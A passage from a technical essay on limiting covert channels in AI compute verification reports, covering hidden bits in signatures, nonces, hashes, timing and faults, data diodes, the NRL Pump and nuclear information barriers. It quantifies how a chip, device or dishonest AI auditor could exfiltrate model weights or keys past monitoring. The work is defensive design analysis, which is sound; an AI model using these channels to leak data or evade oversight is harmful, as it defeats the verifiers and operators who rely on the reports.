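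A chip can also exceed its average rate in bursts. Under the 1% rule, it averages about 5 hidden bits an hour, but if the limit applies only to the daily total, the chip can use all 14 allowed gaps in the first hour and send 44 bits. The verifier should therefore limit gaps per hour as well as per day.

Moskowitz and Kang propose adding a "small message criterion" to the usual capacity limit. It covers the length of the message, the time in which it could leak, and how accurately it would arrive. They don't suggest any values, since these depend on the secret. Accuracy matters because a slightly garbled message may still be useful. A 256-bit key that arrives with up to five wrong bits leaves a thief about nine billion candidates, which a computer can try quickly.

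An operator who changes a 256-bit key every day could reasonably require that at most 128 bits of it leak before each change. A single chip on a fixed schedule, with a 1% allowance for gaps, just meets this requirement because it can leak 116 bits a day. But if all 100,000 chips hold the key, together they can send about 8,000 bits a minute, enough for 31 keys. The requirement is therefore realistic only for keys that very few chips can read.

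### Upper limits and working attacks

These figures don't show that anyone has built a channel that fast. Reaching capacity can require very long codes and a lot of computation by the receiver. In *Sequential decoding for the exponential server timing channel*, another paper from 2000, Sundaresan and Verdú showed that a method with manageable computation can achieve half the capacity of an exponential queue. A real attacker might achieve much less, especially through firmware that also has to stay unnoticed.

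A defender should still plan for the upper limit, because a demonstration proves only that a channel can carry at least a certain amount, and the next attacker may do better. However, planning this way may rule out a useful report that nobody could have exploited in practice.

The upper limit is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Some mistakes have a small effect. If the receiver's clock is twice as precise as the analyst assumed, each heartbeat carries one extra bit. Overlooking a device's nonce causes a much larger error, because its 256 bits are more than 3,000 times the 0.081 bits per heartbeat that remain on a fixed schedule.

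### Adding up 100,000 chips

Multiplying one chip's capacity by the number of chips gives the total only if the chips send different data and the receiver can tell them apart. With signed heartbeats it can, because each signature identifies its chip. It couldn't if a device trusted by both sides collected the heartbeats and reported only how many were missing. Under the 1% rule, that number is between 0 and 1,000, so it can carry 10 bits a minute, or about 14,000 a day, compared with 11.6 million a day for the individual heartbeats. However, the verifier would no longer learn which chips' heartbeats were missing, and would have to ask when the number looked suspicious.

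The timing capacities of chips that share a link may not add up either. *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2006) shows that two senders using the same exponential queue have a combined timing capacity no higher than one sender's, even if they cooperate perfectly, because the queue's processing speed limits them both. If 100,000 chips report through one slow gateway, the gateway therefore limits how much they can hide in the timing of their reports. The amounts they can hide in the reports' contents still add up.

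Multiplying one chip's capacity by the number of chips also assumes that each chip leaks different data. If 100,000 chips all leak the same 256-bit key, the receiver just gets 100,000 copies of it. If each chip picks pieces of a model at random, many pieces arrive repeatedly while others are still missing. Collecting the whole compressed 70-billion-parameter model in 384-bit pieces would then take about 20 times as many reports as a coordinated leak. Better coding could remove most of that inefficiency, so a defender shouldn't rely on it. If an operator is smuggling out its own model and can assign the pieces in advance, the right estimate is one chip's capacity times the number of chips.

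## Fixing the content, size and timing of reports

A sender can hide data in a report only where it has a choice, so a designer can shrink the channel by removing choices. The designer would normally drop fields first, then round measurements, allow only one encoding, pad every report to the same length, send reports on a fixed schedule, combine many chips into one report, and cap the total amount of data sent.

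### A sample report

Suppose the verifier wants to know how much computing a site with 100,000 chips does each day. In the first draft of the rules, every chip sends a signed report once a minute with its temperature, power draw, utilization and any error messages.

| Part of the report | Free bits |
|---|---|
| Temperature in tenths of a degree, which an auditor can confirm to within 1 degree | 4.4 |
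| Power in tenths of a watt, which an auditor can confirm to within 5 watts | 6.7 |
| Utilization in tenths of a percentage point, which an auditor can confirm to within 2 points | 5.4 |
| Error messages, up to 100 bytes of free text | 800 |
| Order of the fields and optional spaces | 20.6 |
| Time of sending, one of 2,000 slots | 11 |
| Signature | 384 |
| Total | 1,232 |

The row on order and spaces assumes that the report uses JSON, a common text format. With four fields, JSON allows 24 orders and has 16 places where the sender can add or omit a space.

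The site sends 144 million of these reports a day, which together have room for 177 billion hidden bits. At that rate, the compressed 70-billion-parameter model would leak in under ten hours. To meet the budget of 64 million bits a day, the designer has to cut the hidden capacity by a factor of 2,800.

### Fewer and coarser fields

A field belongs in the report only if the verifier would act on it. Temperature doesn't measure how much the site computed, so it can be removed. The error text can be replaced with a code from a list of 16, which holds at most 4 bits instead of 800. Together, these two changes remove 806 bits, including the bits saved by having fewer fields to reorder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* drops timestamps from its monitoring messages for the same reason, and has both parties record the arrival times themselves.

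The verifier loses some useful information. Temperature readings could have exposed a chip that reports less power than it uses, and a fixed list of codes has no entry for a new kind of fault. Dropping fields fails when they are later added back, typically as a code for "other" with room for a comment.

Rounding removes digits that nobody can check. In the first draft, 101 values for a chip's power are plausible. If the chip may report only multiples of 100 watts, usually only one is. When its power is close to 450 watts, both 400 and 500 are plausible, and the choice between them can hide one bit. Rounding utilization to the nearest ten percentage points also leaves at most one bit, so the two readings together can hide at most 2 bits, down from 12.

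The report format has to enforce the rounding, for example by storing power as a whole number from 0 to 7. If software only displays fewer digits, the receiver can still read the original number.

Rounding works less well against a program that signals by changing the chip's workload, because the readings then accurately reflect the chip's power use. With eight permitted power values, each reading can still carry three hidden bits.

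Rounding makes the verifier's information less accurate, and the errors don't always average out. If each of a site's 100,000 chips runs at 94% utilization and reports 90%, the site's total is too low by 96,000 chip-hours a day. If only the total leaves the site, the system should add up the exact readings before rounding.

### One form, one length, one time

A canonical encoding gives each set of values exactly one string of bytes. It fixes the order of the fields and the format of each number, and forbids optional spaces. In the three-field sample report, this removes 14.6 bits of covert capacity and has almost no downside for the verifier, although adding a field later requires a new version of the format. The encoding doesn't prevent hidden data if the receiving software accepts deviations from it. A simple test is to decode each report, encode the values again, and reject the report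 if any byte differs.

Padding every report to the same length mainly protects against outsiders. Someone on the network who can't decrypt a report can still see its length, so if reports with an error code are longer, they can tell that the chip had an error. Padding hides this difference, but it doesn't reduce what a receiver who can read the report can learn. Because the length is fixed, the verifier loses detail when a minute produces more errors than the report can hold. The padding can also carry hidden data unless the rules require it to be all zeros and someone checks that it is.

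On a fixed schedule, each chip reports at the same point in every minute. This removes nearly all of the 11 bits, though a sender can still encode a little by leaving reports out. The verifier may learn of an error up to a minute late. The schedule fails if the sender keeps the clock, because the sender could then blame a deliberate delay on clock drift. The device that releases the reports should therefore keep the time.

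After these changes, each report has 390 free bits, and 384 of them are in the signature. With 100,000 chips each signing a report every minute, the site could still leak 56 billion bits a day, about a third of the original amount. Trimming fields achieves little while the chips sign this many reports.

### One report for the whole site

A device inside the site can collect the chips' readings, check their signatures, and send a single report once a day. This requires a device that both sides trust, or several that check one another. The site report needs only three values:

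- chip-hours used, in steps of 24,000 (1% of the site's maximum)
- energy used, in steps of 1% of the maximum
- chip failures: under 100, 100 to 199, 200 to 399, or 400 and over

The first two fields have 101 possible values each and the third has four. The report can therefore take 40,804 forms, so its contents can hide at most 15.3 bits, even if the device falsifies all three.

| After this step | Free bits per report | Reports per day | Free bits per day |
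|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1,232 | 144 million | 177 billion |
| Temperature and error text dropped | 426 | 144 million | 61 billion |
| Power and utilization rounded | 416 | 144 million | 60 billion |
| One permitted encoding | 401 | 144 million | 58 billion |
| Constant length | 401 | 144 million | 58 billion |
| Fixed schedule | 390 | 144 million | 56 billion |
| One site report a day | 399 | 1 | 399 |
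| Signature without free bits | 15 | 1 | 15 |

At 399 bits a day, leaking the model would take hundreds of thousands of years, but an encryption key still fits into one report. To protect keys, the designer also has to close the channel in the signature, with a unique signature or a jointly chosen random number. Leaking a 256-bit key would then take 17 days, so an operator who changes keys daily faces little risk.

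This also leaves the verifier with less detail. An undeclared job could use just under 1,000 chips every day and still fit within one step of the chip-hours figure. If those chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. Inspectors would have to catch a training run of that size under the proposal for monitoring AI chips in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

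The designer can keep daily rounding errors from adding up over the year without adding bits to the report. The device keeps an exact running total for the year, rounds it down to a whole number of steps, and reports how many steps the rounded total has risen since the day before. The daily figure still has 101 possible values, but rounding can hide at most 24,000 chip-hours over the whole year, compared with 8.8 million when the device rounds each day separately.

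Combining reports doesn't hide individual chips' readings if the verifier can choose the groups. A verifier who gets one total for 100,000 chips and another for 99,999 of them can subtract to find the missing chip's reading. The parties should therefore fix the groups in advance.

A cap on all data leaving the site limits leaks even if the rest of the analysis contains mistakes. The site report with a 384-bit-curve signature fits into 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits. If the link carries only one such message a day, the compressed model would take about 120,000 years to leak, even if every bit could carry leaked data. A cap can also stop a verifier with a well-founded suspicion from getting more information, so the parties may want to allow a few extra reports a year. The cap fails if some traffic doesn't count towards it, such as diagnostic files that a technician sends to the manufacturer.

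### Verdicts instead of data

If the verifier needs to know only whether the site kept to its limit, the device can make the comparison itself and send a yes or a no. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this for chips with built-in compliance processors. The processors would combine detailed claims from many chips into a statement that training a model took less than some total amount of computation, without giving the actual amount.

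A yes-or-no verdict holds at most one bit, but it gives the verifier no way to notice anything unusual. A site that uses 99% of its limit gets the same verdict as an idle one. The verifier could compare a reported energy figure with what the power company supplied, but it has no such check for a "yes", so its confidence depends almost entirely on the device.

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on this problem since the 1980s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes their work as a useful precedent for AI treaties, which would also involve sensitive information, well-resourced adversaries and nationwide stocks of dual-use items. But it predicts that states will be less willing to accept costly verification for AI.

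The radiation that identifies an object as a nuclear warhead also reveals details of its design. An information barrier is a machine that measures the radiation, analyses it internally, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail, which can be a green or red light. It either checks the object against agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compares it with a template, which is a stored measurement of a genuine warhead. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) explains that any useful measurement of a classified object is classified, but the result of comparing it with an unclassified threshold is not.

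Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, imagined an inspector who may examine everything, can tell the other inspectors only one bit of information, and then forgets the whole visit. CIVET would replace this inspector with a cheap, nearly obsolete computer that has no permanent memory. Every measurement would take the same time, so that its duration revealed nothing, and the screen would show as little as possible.

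Sastre also considered who should hold the equipment, and when. The host would control the machine before the inspection and check it for hidden transmitters, because a leak of the weapon design would be immediate and permanent. The inspectors would take the machine home afterwards, look for tampering, and only then accept the result. They could wait because a few miscounted warheads do little harm if the deception is discovered days later. A reporting device in a data centre runs continuously, so there is no natural moment to hand it over. The parties could swap it for an identical one every few months and wipe its memory before the verifier takes it away.

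Brookhaven National Laboratory built CIVET in the early 1990s, with a custom circuit board and no operating system. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that it was used on warheads and their components in exercises under the US Department of Energy. Russian experts later studied the design. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) lists its simple hardware and detailed documentation as strengths. CIVET's commercial software libraries remained one open question, since the Russians had no description of them.

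TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories developed from 1999 to 2001, compares gamma rays with a template. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a computer with a steel plate between its classified and unclassified halves. The halves exchange only whole numbers, sent as flashes of light through pinholes in the plate. The unclassified half looks up each number in a fixed list and displays the matching message, much like the error codes in the sample report.

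TRIS makes three exceptions: a public key, a number that the inspectors use to check the firmware, and the resulting hash. All three cross the plate before the classified half has read or measured anything secret. AI sites could do the same by having new devices send their certificates and public keys before anyone loads a model.

Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that TRIS reliably identified several types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, the American warhead plant. American experts demonstrated another barrier to Russian officials in 2000, and Russia demonstrated its own to a joint audience in 2009. China also built one, and Britain and Norway built one together. But the arms treaties of the time counted missiles, submarines and bombers, so no inspector had to rely on a barrier.

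The unsolved problem is trust in the machine. The host worries about an unknown side channel, and the inspectors worry about a hidden trapdoor that lets a fake warhead pass. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia still say the crux of the problem is a barrier that inspectors can authenticate. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, written more than 20 years after TRIS, also describes trust in the measurement system as a major challenge. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a team that specializes in finding security weaknesses warns that information barriers are particularly likely to provide a feeling of security without actual security.

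This record suggests that a one-bit output solves only the easier half of the problem. Adding up chip-hours and comparing the sum with a limit is simpler than analysing a gamma-ray spectrum, so a barrier that does this may be easier to inspect than TRIS. It is much harder to build a simple machine that can decide what an AI system was used for.

### Forty questions

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes using an AI model in the role of Sastre's imaginary inspector. The model runs in protected hardware, reads the operator's files, and answers the verifier's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks any other output. Rowstron tested a prototype on the code of 21 published computer science papers, but only emulated the protected hardware. When the verifier received the wrong paper, the system always concluded that the code did not match it.

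A verifier that may ask any yes-or-no question can learn a secret one bit at a time. It could ask whether the first bit of an encryption key is 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits each session to about 40 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so each answer carries at most two bits. A session can therefore leak at most about 80 bits, which Rowstron considers too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key.

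That is true of one session, but at one bit per answer, seven sessions would reveal the whole key. The budget therefore has to cover the secret's entire lifetime, every session, and every verifier that might share its answers with others.

The parties can also agree on the questions beforehand, so that nobody can ask about a key. A leak would then require a dishonest auditor, who would be hard to catch if the questions were vague. In Rowstron's test, 18 answers to questions about matters such as code quality changed when the verifier got a different paper but the same code. An auditor who can defend either answer to a question can leak one bit by choosing between them.

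The 80-bit limit covers only the answers, so a dishonest auditor would also have better places to hide information, such as the signature that comes with each answer. At the end of the session, the verifier also receives an encrypted log that only the operator can open, and the auditor could fill it with anything. The operator should keep the log and send the verifier at most a hash of it.

The time an answer takes is another channel. In Rowstron's test, six simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. A verifier who can measure to the second could distinguish 111 different times in that range. The timing could therefore carry up to 6.8 bits, more than three times as many as the answer itself. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but the prototype does not do this.

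### Hashes and salts

Sometimes the verifier only needs to be able to check data later. Shavit proposed that chips record hashes of the model's weights at intervals during training. The operator keeps the weights, and if inspectors later ask for them, the hash shows whether they are the original ones. The hash of a 70-gigabyte snapshot is only 32 bytes. Shavit wanted as few snapshots as possible because the other chips in a training run may have to wait while one chip takes its snapshot. Taking fewer snapshots also leaves fewer hashes in which to hide data.

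A hash has a fixed size but looks random, so a dishonest chip could send a 256-bit encryption key in its place and nobody could tell by looking. The operator therefore has to recompute every hash from its own copy of the data, which means storing each snapshot or being able to reproduce it exactly.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has the operator recompute every hash that the monitoring devices send. But the verifier receives the hashes at the same time as the operator, so the operator would discover a false one only after the verifier had received it. Since a single false hash can contain a whole key, a device on the link should hold each hash until the operator has confirmed it.

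A hash also fails to protect data that someone can guess. The site report has only 40,804 possible forms. If the site sent just a hash of the three values, the verifier could hash every form in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The standard solution is a salt, a long random number hashed together with the data. The verifier can't test guesses without the salt, which it receives only when the operator has to reveal the data.

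The verifier must not pick the salt, because it could then test guesses about the data. The reporting device shouldn't pick it either, because it could hide data in its choice. If the main danger is spying, the operator should pick the salt. The operator still couldn't change the data later, because it can't feasibly find a different salt and different data that produce the same hash.

An operator who wants to smuggle out data could try many salts until the hash begins with the bits they want to send. With a trillion tries, they could hide about 40 bits in each hash. To prevent this, the operator could commit to one secret number at the start and calculate each day's salt from that number and the date. Inspectors' equipment inside the site could check the calculation without revealing the secret number outside. The operator may still be able to change the hash by altering the data itself,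 for instance by changing an unimportant digit in one of the weights. Publishing only one hash a day would limit this leak to tens of bits a day, which is a negligible fraction of a model but a significant part of a cryptographic key.

The operator should also hash each value separately, with its own salt. TRIS signs its template as a single file, so the host can't show inspectors any part of it to build confidence. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) instead describes putting the template on punched cards and using masks to uncover chosen features while the rest stays secret. Separate hashes would similarly let an operator reveal a site's energy use for one day without revealing its chip-hours.

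### Errors and retries

A device can also send data by failing on purpose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and calls for an agreed fault rate above which the parties become suspicious. As with missing heartbeats, the timing of the faults can carry more data. If the rules allow up to three failed daily reports a year, a device can choose among about 8.1 million patterns of failure, which encodes about 23 bits.

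The parties should base the limit on how often equipment fails by accident in tests. If one daily report in 1,000 fails, an honest site would exceed a limit of three failures a year only about once in 1,800 years. If one in 100 fails, it would exceed that limit about every other year. In that case, the parties would have to choose between frequent false alarms and a limit too high to be of much use.

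A retry must repeat the same bytes, since a fresh signature would give the device another 384 bits in which to hide data. A failed report should produce one fixed error message, and the explanation for the failure should stay inside the site.

The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens if failures exceed the limit. They could first replace the device with a spare and examine the old one together, then send inspectors if the failures continue. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that the procedure must eventually distinguish a malfunction from malice, but doesn't say how. One reader objected in a comment that a cheater could stay within the normal fault rate while the verifier got used to false alarms and learned to ignore real ones.

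The limit answers this objection for hidden messages because it caps the leak at 23 bits a year. An operator could still use a fault to conceal a day of forbidden computing. But if the site reports increases in a running total, the missing day's chip-hours will appear in the next successful report.

### Fuzzy time

Engineers can also try to hide the timing of events with random delays. In the early 1990s, Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed a version called fuzzy time for the VAX security kernel, which separated users with different clearances on the same computer. A program could send 1,000 bits per second to another by either flooding their shared connection to memory or leaving it idle during each millisecond. The receiver needed an accurate clock to read the signal. Fuzzy time removed accurate clocks by delivering everything that could serve as one at random intervals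 averaging 20 milliseconds.

Hu reported that this reduced the channel to less than ten bits per second. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* reports that this figure was the speed of an attack the developers had built and tried, so it was only a lower limit on the channel's capacity. Neither Hu nor Gray managed to calculate the true capacity. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

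Fuzzy time also needs many high-quality random numbers. The VAX designers had to accept lower-quality ones to get enough, and an attacker who can predict the delays, or reconstruct them later, can subtract them from the observed timings. Gray's alternative used a regular clock. On every tick, a random bit decided whether the processors shared the memory connection normally or in a secure mode. Designers could calculate the channel's remaining capacity, and could close it completely by always using the secure mode.

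For compliance reports, a fixed schedule is better than random timing. It needs no random numbers, its covert channel capacity is easy to calculate, and a verifier who wants a daily total loses nothing by getting it at midnight. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* accepts either batches or random timing for outgoing messages, but batches at fixed times are safer.

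Delays are a bigger problem when the verifier needs each answer before asking its next question. Rowstron regards variable network delays as a natural defence when the auditor uses a remote AI model, but the VAX experience suggests they would be hard to rely on. If every answer took 20 minutes, a session of 40 questions would last more than 13 hours. That would be tolerable for an occasional audit, but not for a check that must finish before a model can go into use the same afternoon.

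## What one-way links stop and what they let through

Even a site that sends out one short report a day needs a link to the outside. Most network links carry data in both directions, so an outsider may be able to break in through the link that carries the reports. A data diode prevents this because it is a link built so that data can physically pass in only one direction.

### How a data diode works

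Data diodes usually use optical fibre. An ordinary fibre port has a laser for sending and a light detector for receiving. In a data diode, the sending side has only a laser, the receiving side has only a detector, and a single fibre connects them. Software cannot reverse the direction because the receiving side has no laser. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on software rules that an attacker might change.

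Many common programs don't work over a diode because they use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms what it gets. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways*, a manufacturer's page, says that plain diodes can therefore carry only protocols that need no reply. Newer products add software on the sending side that imitates the distant receiver and confirms each message, and software on the other side that passes the messages on. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* definition covers this combination of one-way hardware and software that imitates servers. But NIST's *Data Diode* treats "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" as synonyms, so a buyer should ask what a product contains and which part enforces the direction.

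Nuclear plants use diodes to send readings from control systems to office networks. Engineers in the office can see the readings, but a hacker there can't send commands to the plant. Classified networks often use diodes in the opposite direction, to bring data in without letting secrets out. GCSB, New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, notes that diodes require separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, which makes it much harder for an attacker to break in and take information out by the same path. It recommends higher-assurance diodes for more highly classified networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises treating any gateway between networks as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive network it connects. By that standard, a reporting gateway needs as much protection as the model weights.

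An AI site has to send out readings, as a nuclear plant does, and keep secrets in, as a classified network does. A single diode can't do both, because a diode that lets readings out can also let secrets out.

### Direction and content

A diode doesn't limit what flows in the permitted direction. If it points outward, nobody can use it to send commands to the chips, but a chip can still hide 640 bits in the nonce and signature of every attestation report. A one-gigabit-per-second diode could carry the compressed 70-billion-parameter model out in 70 seconds.

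The lack of a return path hardly slows a leak. The sender can't find out which reports were lost, but it can add redundancy so that the receiver can recover them. If the link loses one report in 20, a good error-correcting code requires only about 5% more reports. A one-way link does prevent an attacker from sending commands to malicious firmware, so the attacker has to decide in advance what it should steal.

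A slow diode is safer. At 300 bits per second, the compressed model would take more than seven years to leak, even if every bit carried stolen data. A 200-byte daily site report would take about five seconds to send. The operator has to make sure the hardware enforces this speed, for example with an electrical filter in front of the laser. Otherwise, malicious electronics could switch the laser on and off much faster than the stated rate.

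If the diode points inward, the verifier can send in challenges, but no answer can leave on that link. The answers need a second link, and a site with one diode in each direction can again receive commands and leak data. Two diodes are still better than one ordinary cable because the operator can set separate rules for each direction, such as allowing one 32-byte challenge in and one 200-byte report out a day.

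### Heartbeats

Heartbeats only have to travel outward, so an outward diode seems to suit them, but it prevents the verifier from asking for a lost heartbeat again. If the link loses one heartbeat in 1,000, a site with 100,000 chips that each send one a minute will lose 144,000 a day. Sending every heartbeat three times would reduce this to about one a week if the losses are independent.

A device at the edge of the site, rather than the chips, should make these copies, byte for byte, and send them at fixed times. If a chip made the copies, it could leak data by varying which of the three it sent, and no heartbeat would be missing as long as it sent at least one. The seven possible patterns could carry 2.8 bits per heartbeat, or about 4,000 bits a day, which is six times the chip's budget.

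Heartbeats also have to be newly signed. Without incoming challenges, an operator could have a chip sign a month's heartbeats in advance, move the chip to a secret site, and send the stored heartbeats on schedule. A timestamp in each heartbeat prevents this only if the chip has a clock that the operator can't change. The verifier could instead send the whole site one challenge a day, which every heartbeat that day must include. The operator could then prepare heartbeats at most one day ahead.

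### Attestation and firmware updates

Attestation depends even more on a path inward, because the verifier sends in a nonce to check that the reply is new. *RFC 9334* also allows timestamps, but they again require a trustworthy clock. The practical choice is to use one diode to carry challenges in and another to carry replies out.

A dishonest verifier could hide instructions to malicious firmware in the nonce. The operator can prevent this by hashing the verifier's nonce with a random number of its own and giving the chip the hash instead. The verifier later receives the operator's number with the report and repeats the calculation. The verifier can't control what the chip receives, and the operator can't prepare a reply before the verifier's nonce arrives. This works against spying, but an operator who wants to smuggle data could hide 256 bits of it in its own number. If smuggling is the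 concern, both parties should generate the number together with a coin-flip protocol.

Firmware updates also need a path inward, and they are the most dangerous thing to let in. A 50-megabyte update holds over a million times as much data as a 40-byte challenge, and it could install a program that hides data in the reports. An inward diode would deliver a malicious update as reliably as a harmless one. The operator should therefore keep updates off the challenge link. It can get the file separately, compare its hash with a published one, test it on spare chips, and carry it in on a disk. The next attestation report will show the verifier that the firmware has changed.

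If the parties send updates through a diode, the sender can't tell whether the file arrived intact, so it has to resend the whole file on a schedule until the receiver has a copy with the right hash.

### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Kang and Moskowitz (1993) note in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that the sender on a one-way link can't detect transmission errors or a crashed receiver, so it may delete messages that nobody has read. Acknowledgements from the receiver solve these problems but reopen a channel in the opposite direction.

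The risk from acknowledgements depends on which way they travel. When a site sends out reports, the verifier's acknowledgements come in, so they can't carry secrets out. They could still carry commands to malicious firmware, for instance through a pattern of acknowledged and ignored reports, so the device at the site's edge should not pass them on to the chips. When the verifier sends data in, the acknowledgements leave the site, and a dishonest receiver can hide secrets in their timing.

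Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) to narrow this channel. It sits between an outside sender and a receiver on a secure network:

1. The sender gives the Pump a message, and the Pump stores it in a buffer that holds n messages.
2. The Pump waits for a random time and then sends the acknowledgement itself.
3. Separately, the Pump delivers the message to the receiver and deletes it once the receiver has acknowledged it.

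The sender therefore never sees the receiver's own acknowledgements. But a buffer alone wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest receiver could stop accepting messages until the buffer was full. Each new message would then have to wait for the receiver to take an old one, so the receiver would control the timing again.

To prevent this, the Pump tracks the receiver's average time to acknowledge recent messages and makes the sender wait a random time with about the same average. When the receiver slows down, the sender does too, so the buffer rarely fills. Honest users lose almost no speed because the receiver was already the bottleneck. The delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If there were one, the receiver could send a clear signal by waiting longer than the maximum.

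Without the random delays, the channel can carry at most one bit in the shortest time an acknowledgement can take. Kang and Moskowitz calculated that the Pump divides this limit by the number of messages its buffer can hold. If the buffer holds 100 messages and the shortest acknowledgement time is one millisecond, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

The factor of n comes from the number of messages it takes to send one clear signal. Suppose the Pump averages over the last 100 messages. The receiver first has to answer quickly 100 times to bring the average down, then stay silent for about as long while the buffer fills. Only then can it send a symbol, which the random delay may still garble. The receiver could also signal by changing the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz didn't fully analyse that method, so their limit for it is a judgment rather than a proof.

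*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) reanalyzed the Pump with more advanced mathematics. If the random delays have a maximum, a dishonest receiver can keep leaking at a steady rate. If they have no maximum, the method studied in the paper can leak only a finite number of bits in total. A real Pump's delays have a maximum, since Kang and Moskowitz expected to cap them eventually so that no message would wait forever.

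Connection failures provide another channel. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz acknowledge in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (1997) that the Pump has to tell the sender when a connection breaks, and that a dishonest receiver can break connections on purpose. Their design sets a minimum wait before anyone can reconnect and records connections that fail often. The receiver can still leak about one bit per connection in each waiting period. With 100 connections and a ten-minute wait, it could leak a 256-bit key in about 26 minutes, though the audit log would show a very suspicious number of failures.

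At 10 bits per second, the compressed model would take over 200 years to leak through the Pump, but a key would take only 26 seconds, so the Pump protects weights well enough but leaks far too fast to protect keys.

The Pump also can't carry attestation replies, because it sends back only simple acknowledgements. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) describes another flaw, in a prototype that delayed TCP's own acknowledgements. TCP could confirm a message before the receiving program had saved it, and the Pump would then delete its copy. The paper concludes that the Pump must wait for the program itself to confirm receipt, and that turning the theory into a working device is hard and involves many problems.

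Compliance checks rarely need a Pump. The same paper mentions a simpler solution, sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals, but rejects it because the interval would have to be long enough for the slowest case. That delay is a serious problem for a busy database, the use the Pump's designers had in mind, but a minor one for a verifier that sends a challenge once a day. If the site confirms at midnight whether the day's challenge arrived, the acknowledgement can leak at most one bit a day. The Pump makes more sense if the verifier has to send in large amounts of data quickly.

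### A one-way link into an auditing room

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a stricter one-way link for AI treaties. Monitoring devices record hashes of the data that enters and leaves groups of AI chips. The verifier later picks some of these hashes, and the operator has to bring the matching data into an auditing room inside its own facility, where computers that the verifier trusts examine it. The verifier's choices come in on one link and the results leave on another, where both sides can check them.

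The incoming link has to be strictly one-way because the verifier's computers receive the operator's secrets in readable form. If those computers could send data back along that link, the data would bypass every check on the results.

The draft therefore gives the sender a laser and no receiver, and gives the receiver a detector and no laser or other part designed to emit light. It also puts an optical isolator on the fibre, which lets light through in only one direction. A typical isolator has two polarizing filters set at 45 degrees to each other, with a magnetic crystal between them that rotates the light's polarization by 45 degrees. Light going forward lines up with the second filter and passes. Light coming back is rotated another 45 degrees in the same direction, so it arrives at right angles to the first filter, which blocks it.

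An isolator weakens returning light but doesn't remove all of it, and it works properly only near the wavelength it was made for. Even without a laser, the receiver might send a signal back by varying how much of the incoming light it reflects. The operator therefore also monitors the fibre on both sides of the diode, using passive splitters, in which two fused glass fibres share the light, to get a copy of the signal. Any signal in the blocked direction is a violation, so the operator can raise the alarm without decoding it.

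The splitters also let the operator read the challenges, as long as the verifier doesn't encrypt them. The operator can then reject anything that isn't on the list of hashes already recorded. The verifier can still convey about 20 bits by choosing one of a million hashes, which is enough for a short command to malicious equipment in the auditing room. The parties can remove this choice by drawing the hashes at random together.

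### What inspectors still have to check

The draft favors optical parts mainly because they are much easier to inspect than chips. Inspectors only have to prove that a splitter or isolator contains no electronics, rather than that millions of transistors are harmless. The draft proposes that both sides inspect these parts at random. If an inspection would destroy a part, they should be able to swap it out with almost no notice and send it to a laboratory.

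Inspectors should examine the equipment at both ends of the link. Many lasers have a small built-in detector that measures their output, and this detector could pick up returning light in a sender that is supposed to be unable to receive. Inspectors should also check that the isolator faces the right way and blocks the wavelengths that the equipment on either side could produce. The operator's monitoring detectors must cover the same wavelengths. Commercial data diodes may also have a maintenance port or a shared control board that connects the two sides electrically.

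Even a perfect diode can't stop data from travelling over another cable next to it. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the cabling around the verifier's devices and of everyone who enters the data centre, along with sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. The design exists only on paper, and its author has asked engineers to look for mistakes. A prototype for testing attacks would at least be cheap to build, since the link needs only parts that are already on sale.

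## Gateways that both sides can check

A one-way link doesn't restrict what travels over it, so someone still has to run a device at the edge of the site that reads each message, overwrites its free fields and sends it on schedule. If the operator runs this device, the verifier has to worry that it lets smuggled data through. If the verifier runs it, a foreign machine reads the operator's traffic. A chip that both sides have inspected would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to inspect a chip thoroughly enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

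Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a design called the Secure Gateway Device, in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Each side relies on its own processors, and passive splitters give it a copy of what the other side's processors send. The only parts that both sides have to trust are pieces of glass, which they can inspect.

### An answer on its way out

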